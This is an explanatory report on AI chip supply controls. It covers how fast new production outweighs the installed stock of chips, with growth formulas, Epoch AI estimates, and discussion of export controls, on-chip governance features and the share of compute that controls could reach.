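# Stock versus flow in the durability of AI chip supply controls

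## What are the stock and the flow of AI chips, and what can controls act on?

Controlling the supply of AI chips is one of the main ways governments can influence how AI develops. The stock is the chips already installed around the world, and the flow is the chips that factories add each year. Rules such as the United States' restrictions on chip sales to China act mostly on the flow and don't affect the millions of chips that buyers already own. The size of this gap depends on how fast the world's total computing power grows. If it grows fast enough, new chips will soon provide more computing power than old ones, and a government that controls only production could control most of the total within a few years.

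### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Training produces a model, and inference means running the trained model to produce output. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, for example on long reasoning or on many attempts at one problem. Training and inference both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic done in parallel. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research center at Georgetown University, found that doing the same work on older AI chips or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more.

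"Compute" means the computing power available for AI work. Counting chips measures it badly because some chips are far more powerful than others. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its rated computing power by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Figures in *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, show how large the differences are. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,700 and the H100 cost $34,000, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. One P100 therefore counts as about 0.01 H100e. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the capacity in use, so its average chip was roughly twice as powerful as the average chip from the other four.

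The stock is all the AI compute installed and usable at a given date, and the flow is the compute that manufacturers produce and sell in a period, usually a year. For comparison, suppose a town has 10,000 cars, dealers sell 700 new ones a year, and owners scrap 700 old ones. If the town requires a speed limiter in every new car, about seven years pass before half the cars have one. If sales instead multiply by 2.5 every year, from 700 to 1,750, then 4,375, then nearly 11,000, the cars with limiters outnumber the cars without in the fourth year, even if nobody has scrapped or altered an old car.

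AI chips resemble the town with booming sales. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so the flow's growth factor, the number it multiplies by each year, is about 2.5. Retirement, the removal of chips that fail or are no longer profitable to run, speeds up turnover further.

### From design to data center

A chip joins the stock only after a chain of steps, and at most of them very few firms can do the work.

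| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers draw up the chip's blueprint | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the US; Huawei in China |
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines etch the finest features onto silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Fabrication | Plants turn silicon wafers into logic dies, the part that computes | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, for nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
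| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Memory makers stack fast memory to sit beside the processor | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | A plant joins the logic dies and the memory into one unit | TSMC |
| Data center | Operators install, power and cool thousands of chips together | Mostly a small number of large companies |

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component the four US designers use. From late 2024 to early 2025 they used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging, which limited output until TSMC expanded. In the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. They used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, which are also needed for phones,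 PCs and networking equipment. A limit on HBM or packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI chips, while a limit on logic wafers would affect much of the electronics industry.

Buyers want more AI chips than they can get. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that company leaders planning to add compute consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck (CNAS 2026). As long as that holds, whoever sets the output of a few plants determines how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows.

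Newcomers cannot quickly change this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply as inelastic, with high barriers to entry. EUV machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The main exception to the chain in the table is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US rules and builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

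New AI chips are easy to count because few facilities can make them. Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, reported that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, which efficient AI training needs. Inspectors could establish the total output of cutting-edge chips by monitoring those production lines, much as they oversee the production of nuclear fuel.

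After the sale, owners can resell chips or carry them across borders. Leakage is the fraction of controlled production that reaches users whom the rules exclude. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025.

The contrast with production is one of degree, though. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that a census of existing chips could fairly easily reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centers and already keep records for export rules. But they doubt that anyone could prove that there are no secret government data centers, since a government may be able to make companies under its jurisdiction falsify their records.

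### What a control can act on

Sastry, Heim and their seventeen co-authors give the standard account of why compute suits regulation better than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They name four properties:

- Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm spreads at almost no cost.
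- It is quantifiable, since chips have measurable specifications and inspectors can count them.
- Its supply chain is concentrated.

Old AI chips are as detectable, excludable and quantifiable as new ones. Concentration is mainly a feature of chip production, and the case for relying on the flow of new chips depends on that concentration.

Most existing rules restrict who may buy chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid, or require a license for, the sale of listed chips, components and chipmaking equipment to listed countries or buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Rules on buyers redirect the flow of chips but don't necessarily shrink it, because while chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to someone else.

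A government can also limit how many chips factories make. The US and its allies do this to China by withholding EUV machines and HBM, and some proposals would cap production everywhere.

Controls can also act through features built into each chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlines a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware and any required license from the manufacturer or a regulator were up to date. Only a few allied countries would need to agree, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within their borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that such a group of states require location checks in new chips. These checks would detect a chip diverted from Europe to China because it would take a few microseconds longer to answer a signal.

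Such features appear to need little chip area but are far from ready. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks over a chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. But Ansari says on-chip metering of this kind still needs research and development, and cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

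For chips already installed, governments would instead have to find, register and inspect them, and perhaps recall some to add security hardware. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even locate many of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think inspectors could start counting chips at once if countries let them into data centers, and engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

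The controllable share of any of these measures is the fraction of the flow or of the stock that it could cover. This share can differ greatly between the two. For example, a rule that every new chip must have a location check might cover nearly all of the flow in its first year but less than half of the stock.

### The argument

The case for controlling production and leaving old chips alone has four steps, each open to its own test.

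1. The world's AI compute grows fast. This is a matter of measurement: how fast is it growing, and what happens to the argument if growth slows?
2. New chips therefore soon make up most of the stock. Here the test is arithmetic: how do growth and retirement together produce that result, and after how many years?
3. A few firms in a few allied countries produce nearly all of these chips, and will go on doing so. What share of AI computing power could controls actually reach, and could Chinese chip production overturn the argument?
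4. So whoever controls production will control most of the world's AI compute within a few years, even if nobody does anything about chips already sold. The record offers one check: how have export controls changed China's share since 2022? Another is whether the conclusion holds for inference and test-time compute, where older chips may stay useful for longer.

The conclusion is only about old chips' share of the total, and an old chip does not become less powerful when a new one arrives. Shavit notes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. That minimum does not fall as those chips become a smaller share of the total. For a rule meant to keep everyone below a fixed amount of compute, the old stock remains a problem until it wears out.

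Aarne and Petrie think that governing the moving frontier is probably enough, because they expect the actors with the most compute to keep more capable systems than everyone else and to be able to use them to build defenses against weaker systems. If they are right, it is reasonable to consider each actor's share of compute rather than the absolute amount. Their argument is weaker if a certain level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, however far ahead others are.

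### Who has put it forward

The four steps are a reconstruction from pieces of the argument that several authors supply, mostly in passing. CSET's 2020 report presented the concentration of the supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies as an opportunity for export controls. In 2023, Shavit came close to the step from growth to dominance, remarking that the importance of older chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-run trend toward denser and cheaper circuits. That remark concerns better chips, but the rising number of chips sold also makes older chips less important, and a count in H100e captures both effects.

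Later estimates of how long hardware features would take to roll out assume turnover. According to Ansari, the CNAS study allowed 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment. Scher and Thiergart give two to five years for new secure chips, including the time needed for those chips to saturate the compute stock. Their estimate comes closest to an early explicit statement that new chips come to outweigh old ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further, predicting that data centers with non-compliant chips will "soon become useless" once governments have tracked down the chip factories and perhaps some older clusters.

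Epoch AI counts only sales from 2022 onward when it estimates how many Nvidia chips are in use. It reasons that these recent sales should capture a very large majority of the stock, because sales have grown rapidly and a chip typically lasts three to six years.

Other authors see the same growth as a reason for urgency. Shavit urged an early start on hardware features because the sooner they are introduced, the more chips will have them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that every year of delay adds to the pool of chips without them, and puts a high value on retrofitting for that reason. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the features probably need to be in use at scale by 2027 or sooner, because companies plan massive data center construction between 2025 and 2030 and AI development after 2030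 may still run on that hardware.

Both views can be right, because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after the features arrive. Until then, the number of uncovered chips grows as fast as the total stock. Afterwards it stops growing, and uncovered chips become a smaller share of the stock for as long as the flow keeps rising. If construction levels off around 2030, they remain a large share until they are retired.

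If controls are delayed, chip manufacturing may also become less concentrated before they take effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would remove the opportunity for control. Ansari argues that this opportunity is already shrinking. Based on the CNAS figures, built-in features would take five and a half to eight years from the start of development to wide coverage, and Ansari thinks manufacturing may stay concentrated for about that long. Export controls need no new hardware, so they could start affecting supply in 2022.

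## How does growth make new chips most of the stock?

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has quadrupled in the past two years and no chips have been scrapped. Chips added in those two years then make up three quarters of today's stock. A forecast also depends on how fast the stock grows, how long chips stay in use, and how much of the new production a control catches.

### The share of new chips

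Let the flow grow by the same factor g every year, and suppose it has done so for a long time. If makers sold an amount of compute F in the latest year, they sold F/g in the year before, F/g² in the year before that, and so on. With no retirement, the stock S is the sum of all these years:

S = F + F/g + F/g² + F/g³ + …

Multiplying every term by g gives gS = gF + F + F/g + F/g² + …, and everything after gF is S again. So gS = gF + S, which rearranges to:

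S = F × g / (g − 1)

At g = 2.5 the stock is 1.67 times the latest year's sales, so that single year supplied 60% of it.

Since the stock is always the same multiple of the flow, it also grows by the factor g. It was S/g one year ago and S/g^k k years ago. Those chips are all still running, so their share of today's stock is 1/g^k, which can also be written g^(−k). The chips of the last k years make up the remainder:

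Share of new chips after k years = 1 − g^(−k)

| Growth factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 42% | 3.8 years |

New chips make up half of the stock after one doubling time, because the total has doubled and the old chips are now half of it. After two doublings, new chips make up three quarters of the stock, and after three, seven eighths. The top row of the table is close to the current pace of growth.

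The formula does not include the size of the starting stock. A government that begins controls when the world has 20 million H100e therefore waits just as long for new chips to make up half of the stock as one that begins at 1 million, though it leaves far more old chips uncovered.

Actual sales fit the formula fairly well, though turnover was a little faster than in the top row of the table. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 combined and 5.3 million for 2024. The running total reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips from 2025 therefore made up roughly 66% of the total, and chips from 2024 and 2025 about 92%. Steady growth by a factor of 2.5 a year would give 60% and 84%. The actual shares were higher because sales had grown faster than that in the preceding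 years, leaving fewer old chips in the total. The estimates also omit some makers before 2024, so they slightly understate the share of older chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the same reasoning to count only sales since 2022. According to the report, the last two years of shipments would dominate the stock "even if chips had infinite lifetimes". Epoch AI calculates a value for g^(−k) when it considers second-hand Nvidia chips, which its method may count twice. Nvidia's total grew about 2.3-fold a year, so if owners resell their chips after three years, resold chips should make up less than 1/2.3³, or one twelfth, of the total.

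Old chips make up a smaller share of total computing power as buyers add new ones, even if the old chips lose no power themselves. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came out in 2020, could together perform 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2022 and 8.2 × 10²⁰ at the end of 2024. Over those two years their share of all Nvidia compute fell from 87% to 21%, because buyers added so many chips of the next generation, Hopper.

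The wait is longer than the table suggests in two situations. One is when a rule takes effect only with a new generation of chips, such as a rule requiring a security feature that designers cannot add to current models. Hopper chips went from 3% of Nvidia's total in early 2023 to 49% a year later, and passed half in the following quarter. When the total grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, it doubles in ten months, so Hopper took several months longer than the formula gives. This is because the formula measures time from when nearly all new chips are of the new kind, and Nvidia kept selling Ampere chips while Hopper production built up. Epoch AI's rougher estimate is that new flagship chips take up to three years to make up most of Nvidia's installed compute.

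The other is the delay between sale and use, since operators need time to install chips. If installation takes three months, the compute running today equals the compute sold up to three months ago. At growth of 2.5x a year, the running stock is then about 20% smaller than the sold stock. Epoch AI gets the same result from its sales data, with 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 out of 20 million sold, or about 12 million if installation takes six months. With a three-month delay, a rule on new sales covers 50% of running compute after one year instead of 60%, and 80% after two years instead of 84%.

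### What retirement adds

Old chips do eventually leave the stock. In the simplest case every chip runs for exactly L years and then stops. The stock then consists only of chips from the last L years, which by the formula above are 1 − g^(−L) of all the compute ever sold. The amount of new compute is the same as before, but it is now a share of this smaller total:

Share of new chips with retirement = (1 − g^(−k)) / (1 − g^(−L)), for k up to L

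After L years new chips are the whole stock. With a life of five years, a middling estimate, the shares are:

| Growth factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 61% | 85% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 64% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 28% | 51% | 70% |

At annual growth of 2.5x, chips more than five years old account for only 1% of all compute ever sold, so removing them changes almost nothing. At 1.2x they account for 40%, and removing them shortens the time until new chips make up half the stock from 3.8 years to just under two. Retirement therefore hardly matters while growth is fast, but it would account for much of the turnover if growth became slow.

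Epoch AI tested how chip lifespan affects its Nvidia estimates. Its main model assumes chips last five years on average, with some failing earlier and some later. When it changed the average to three or nine years, estimated growth stayed at a factor of 2.3 a year. The estimated compute in use was about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second with a three-year average and 4 × 10²¹ with a nine-year average. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its count for all makers.

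The result also depends on which chips drop out. A fixed life assumes that no chip fails early, but some do. If a fifth of the existing chips dropped out each year regardless of age, the old share after k years would be (0.8/g)^k. New chips would then make up 68% of the stock after one year at growth of 2.5, and 33% at growth of 1.2. The effect at high growth is no longer trivial, but it only shortens an already short wait for new chips to become most of the stock.

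Both versions assume the same chip life for every owner. But a buyer who can't get new chips has good reason to keep old ones running after others would have replaced them. The chips that a control misses will therefore probably retire later than average, in which case the tables overstate how much retirement helps.

### When the control catches only part of production

So far every new chip has counted as controlled. In practice, any given rule misses some makers, and some of the chips it covers leak. Let a be the share of new compute that remains under control after both losses. If covered makers produce 95% of new compute and 10% of their output leaks, then a = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%. The 10% is an invented round number. The 95% is about right for a rule that covers every maker except Chinese ones, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 530,000 H100e in 2025 and that all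 the makers it tracks sold more than 10 million.

Let C0 be the share of the stock already under control on the day the measure starts. For a feature that exists only in new chips, C0 is zero. For a government that has already registered its large data centers, it is higher. After k years the stock is a mixture of new chips, of which a share a is controlled, and old chips, of which a share C0 is controlled:

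Controlled share after k years = a × (1 − g^(−k)) + C0 × g^(−k)

Suppose 85.5% of new chips are controlled (a), 20% of the initial stock is controlled (C0), and the total stock grows 2.5-fold each year. After two years, new chips are 84% of the stock and old chips 16%. Controlled new chips are then 0.855 × 0.84 = 71.8% of the stock and controlled old chips are 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2%, for a total of 75%. The controlled share is 59% after one year and 81% after three. If the stock grew 1.2-fold each year instead, the controlled share would be only 48% after three years.

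A rearrangement makes the limit easier to see:

Controlled share after k years = a − (a − C0) × g^(−k)

The controlled share starts at C0 and moves toward a ceiling, a, with the gap shrinking by a factor of g each year. In the example, the ceiling is 85.5%, and faster growth would only bring the share up to it sooner. To raise the ceiling, a government has to reduce leakage or bring more makers under the rule. Halving leakage to 5% would raise it to about 90%.

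If a is below one half, growth will never bring a majority of the stock under the control. If a is lower than C0, growth reduces the controlled share. For example, if inspectors had registered 90% of the stock, but only 60% of new production came under the same rules and the stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the controlled share would fall to 72% after one year and 65% after two.

The ceiling also doesn't show absolute amounts. In the main example, the uncontrolled share falls from 80% to 19% in three years, but the whole stock grows almost sixteenfold, so the amount of uncontrolled compute rises to more than three and a half times its starting level. Old chips make up only about a quarter of that compute. The rest comes from leakage and from makers outside the rule, which together overtake old chips as a source of uncontrolled compute soon after the second year. Tracking down old chips therefore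 becomes a minor part of the problem within a few years.

With retirement, the mixture works the same way, except that the new-chip share from the second table replaces 1 − g^(−k). Old chips make up the rest.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

The formula holds only if growth is steady, compute can be added across chips, a is constant, and the control itself does not affect growth.

Growth has not been steady. Epoch AI reports that the compute added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, far faster than it has grown since. But if no chips are retired, the share of old chips depends only on how many times the stock has multiplied since the start. If the stock is ten times as large, old chips are a tenth of it, whether the growth came evenly or in one burst. Steady growth matters for predicting when the stock will be that large, because a lasting slowdown could delay that by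 many years.

Adding chips up in H100e is also a simplification, because the unit is based on a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. Epoch AI calls this rate an imperfect proxy for performance in real use. Its *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity index covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains. With 4.6 as g, new chips would make up 78% of capacity after one year, against 62% with 2.6. Counting in H100e therefore understates turnover for agentic inference, but it would overstate turnover for work that old chips do nearly as well as new ones.

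The constancy of a is the assumption I would trust least over a long period, because nothing in the arithmetic holds it in place.

Chipmakers outside the controls may expand faster than those under them, and smugglers may become more or less effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, makes a distinction that fits the formula. Selling chips to a country has a fairly short-term effect because chips last only a few years, while chipmaking capacity can keep producing chips for many years. The commentary's main concern is a country that joins the treaty, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

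If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold each year, a smuggled batch equal to 5% of today's stock would be 0.3% of the stock three years later. By contrast, a new group of factories that supplies 5% of world output and grows as fast as the rest of the industry lowers *a* by five percentage points for as long as it runs.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that new production would become much harder to track if the supply chain spread out. A new method of making AI chips without today's enormous plants could cause this, but the study calls that possibility speculative and notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Existing makers outside the controls, mainly in China, could expand much sooner and reduce the share of new production that can be tracked.

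Finally, some controls slow growth itself. Sastry and colleagues discuss a compute reserve, a body that would set the pace of AI progress by acquiring AI chips and then reselling them or leasing out their capacity. They note that it would not change access to existing compute. If such a body held annual growth to a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.5, new chips would be 31% of the stock after two years instead of 84%. The draft treaty's commentary goes further and considers a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Under a complete ban, no new chips would dilute the old ones, and the uncontrolled part of the stock would shrink only as its chips wore out or inspectors found them.

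## How fast is the world's AI computing power growing?

The best current estimate is that new AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) bases this estimate on the compute sold each quarter since 2024. The sixfold surge of 2023 came as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

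It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The data since 2024 cover only about ten quarters, and new chip generations make growth uneven. Nvidia's 2025 B300 chip has about 2.5 times the rated computing power of an H100, so total compute jumps when such a chip ships in volume and may level off before the next one arrives. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no sales from it by the end of its July quarter.

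Shipments of Google's TPUs have meanwhile accelerated. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Quarterly shipments have grown sevenfold in seven quarters, from about 283,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024 to about 2 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cite the latest doubling as one reason for the industry's 2.5-fold growth.

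### How Epoch AI counts chips

Most makers do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia reports its AI compute revenue every quarter, and the total was $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, based mostly on Nvidia's remarks to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price and converts the resulting chip counts into H100e.

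The split among models matters a great deal, because a dollar buys far more computing power in some chips than in others. This is what $12 billion of revenue would mean for three Nvidia chips at Epoch AI's approximate prices:

| Chip | Price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, a weakened version for China | $12,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| H100, at its 2024 price | $28,000 | 430,000 | 1 | 430,000 |
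| B300 | $43,000 | 280,000 | 2.5 | 700,000 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. These errors partly cancel, and the model's total in H100 equivalents is about 7% too low. Since the shortfall is in the newer chips, the model probably understates growth in 2025 slightly.

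Other makers disclose less. For Google, Epoch AI takes Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts sales of networking equipment and sales to other customers, and divides the rest by an estimated chip price based on the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates a price of about $12,000 for the v7, a TPU that entered production in late 2025. One research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same spending would have bought 50% more chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' chip counts.

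It has the least confidence in its Amazon figures. It first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, but in February 2026 Amazon disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can, and most extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The growth rate is more reliable than these estimates because only errors that change over time distort it. If every count were 1.5 times too high, the growth factor would be the same, since the error would cancel.

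One such error could come from chips that Epoch AI doesn't count. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Together, these probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Even if their share had risen from zero to 10% in two years, total compute would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 a year instead of 2.5. Epoch AI also leaves out gaming GPUs, which are much less suitable for large AI work.

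The method is weaker at dating turning points. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, and Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming constant sales within each period. This smooths out sudden changes, so a recent slowdown would take some time to appear in the estimates.

### Why earlier estimates differ

Published growth factors range from 2.3 to 3.3, mostly because they measure different things over different years.

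| Published | What the estimate measures | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia's installed compute, minus retired chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 |
| April 2025 | Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | Up to early 2025 | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales of all major makers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all major makers | Since 2024 | 2.5 |

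The January 2026 figure is high because it includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5). Epoch AI fitted a single exponential trend to the whole period and gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The trend summarized those four years fairly, but it overstated how fast sales were growing by the end.

Gaps in the early data probably raised the figure as well. AMD, Amazon and Huawei are counted only from 2024. In Epoch AI's table, they supply about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year, so part of that quarter's jump came from counting more companies. If the three had held the same share in 2022 and 2023, the fitted growth factor would have been about 3.0. Epoch AI thought the gaps hardly affected the trend, but it based this on the three companies making up under 10% of production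 at that point, which is well below the share in its table.

The Nvidia figure also covers the 2023 surge, but it is the lowest of the four because it measures a stock, which responds late when the flow jumps. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from about 77,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 450,000 a year later. But its installed compute grew only 1.7-fold during 2023, since the new chips were still few compared with the older ones already running. Installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2024, when quarterly sales were rising more slowly but from a much higher level.

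The Nvidia estimate changes little under different assumptions. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. Growth stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 when the researchers varied the annual fall in chip prices from 10% to 40%, varied installation time from one to six months, or dropped the largest computing cluster in each quarter. It fell to 2.1 only when they added up the data by year instead of by quarter.

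The supercomputer figure comes from records of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth to 1.6-fold yearly increases in both the number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip, which multiply to 2.56. Its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the largest machines may not grow at the same pace as the rest. Still, it is useful that counting machines gives nearly the same growth rate as counting sales.

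### How large the stock is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the database in January 2026, reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, not counting cooling and other equipment. The 15 million total included Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025. With the rest of the year included, the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e.

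Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If growth were steady, the two factors would be equal. The stock has been growing a little faster than the flow because sales grew so quickly in 2023 and 2024 that there were few older chips to slow the stock's growth rate. The gap should now close. Sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100e. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times that, they would add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million at the end of the year, 2.6 times the total a year earlier. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) also puts the latest annual growth in compute at 2.6-fold.

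These totals include delivered chips still waiting for installation, and the wait varies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to first income. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale well before a data center receives the chip, for example when it sells to a company that assembles servers.

A constant delay between selling chips and running them does not affect the growth factor, because the stock of running chips follows the same path as sales a few months later. A shrinking delay, like CoreWeave's, makes running compute grow faster than sales for a while.

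### How long chips last

Epoch AI assumes that chips last three to six years, but calls the exact figures a matter of controversy. The evidence on hardware failure comes mainly from two large systems. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found one failure for every 2.9 years that a chip ran. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every nine years that a chip ran.

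A failure does not always end a chip's life, so these figures are minimum lifetimes. They can still show how much of the stock might be gone at worst. Suppose every failure were final and struck at random, on average once in M years. With steady growth by a factor g, the surviving part of all compute ever sold would be:

Surviving share = ln g / (ln g + 1/M)

At g = 2.5, the H100 failure rate leaves 89% of the compute in use and the Titan rate leaves 73%, which would be about 18 million and 15 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The H100 rate is more relevant because H100s still make up a large part of the stock, but it was measured over 54 days, which is too short to show how chips wear out with age.

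Owners may also switch off working chips that are no longer profitable to run, but this would have had little effect on the total so far. Chips sold in 2022 came to about 280,000 H100e, so retiring all of them by the end of 2025 would have lowered the total by 1.4%.

Demand in 2026 has given owners a reason to keep older chips running. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI built in 2024, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shows that chips around two years old were still valuable, but it provides little evidence about chips that are five or six years old. If rents stay high, the average working life of a chip is probably longer than the three years guessed here.

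### What the measured rate implies

At the measured growth factor of 2.5 per year, the formula gives new chips an 84% share of the stock after two years. A reasonable range for g is from 2.2, the bottom of the interval for Nvidia's installed base, to 3, the growth factor of the whole stock in 2025. Across that range, new chips make up 79% to 89% of the stock after two years, and they reach half of it after about eight to eleven months.

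The range covers uncertainty about how fast compute has been growing, but not any change of pace after the measurements end. The upper end is less likely than the lower end because the flow has been growing about 2.5x a year since 2024, and the stock's growth is slowing toward that rate.

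## What share of AI computing power could controls reach?

Chips designed by US companies provided at least 94% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so rules on those companies could in principle have covered nearly all of it before the chips were sold. Chips already in use are harder to control, because a government has to know who has them and where they are. Published estimates of the controllable share range from under half to nearly all, mostly because they measure different things.

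| What the figure measures | Share of the world's AI compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by US companies | At least 94% | End of 2025 |
| Assigned to a named owner | 78% | End of 2025 |
| Owned by five US companies | 71% | End of 2025 |
| In data centers that Epoch AI has located | 46% | December 2026 |

### Makers, owners and locations

The 94% US share is a lower bound derived from ownership data. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure includes the Nvidia and AMD chips they bought legally and all of Huawei's chips, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns Huawei's whole output to Chinese customers. Huawei therefore made less than 6% of the total, and the four US designers in the data made the rest. Counting the smaller Chinese designers that the data leave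 out would lower the US share a little.

The 94% figure matters most for a control on production, since a US designer has to follow US rules even when TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. But it is an upper limit on the share that controls could reach, because it includes Nvidia chips that smugglers took to China.

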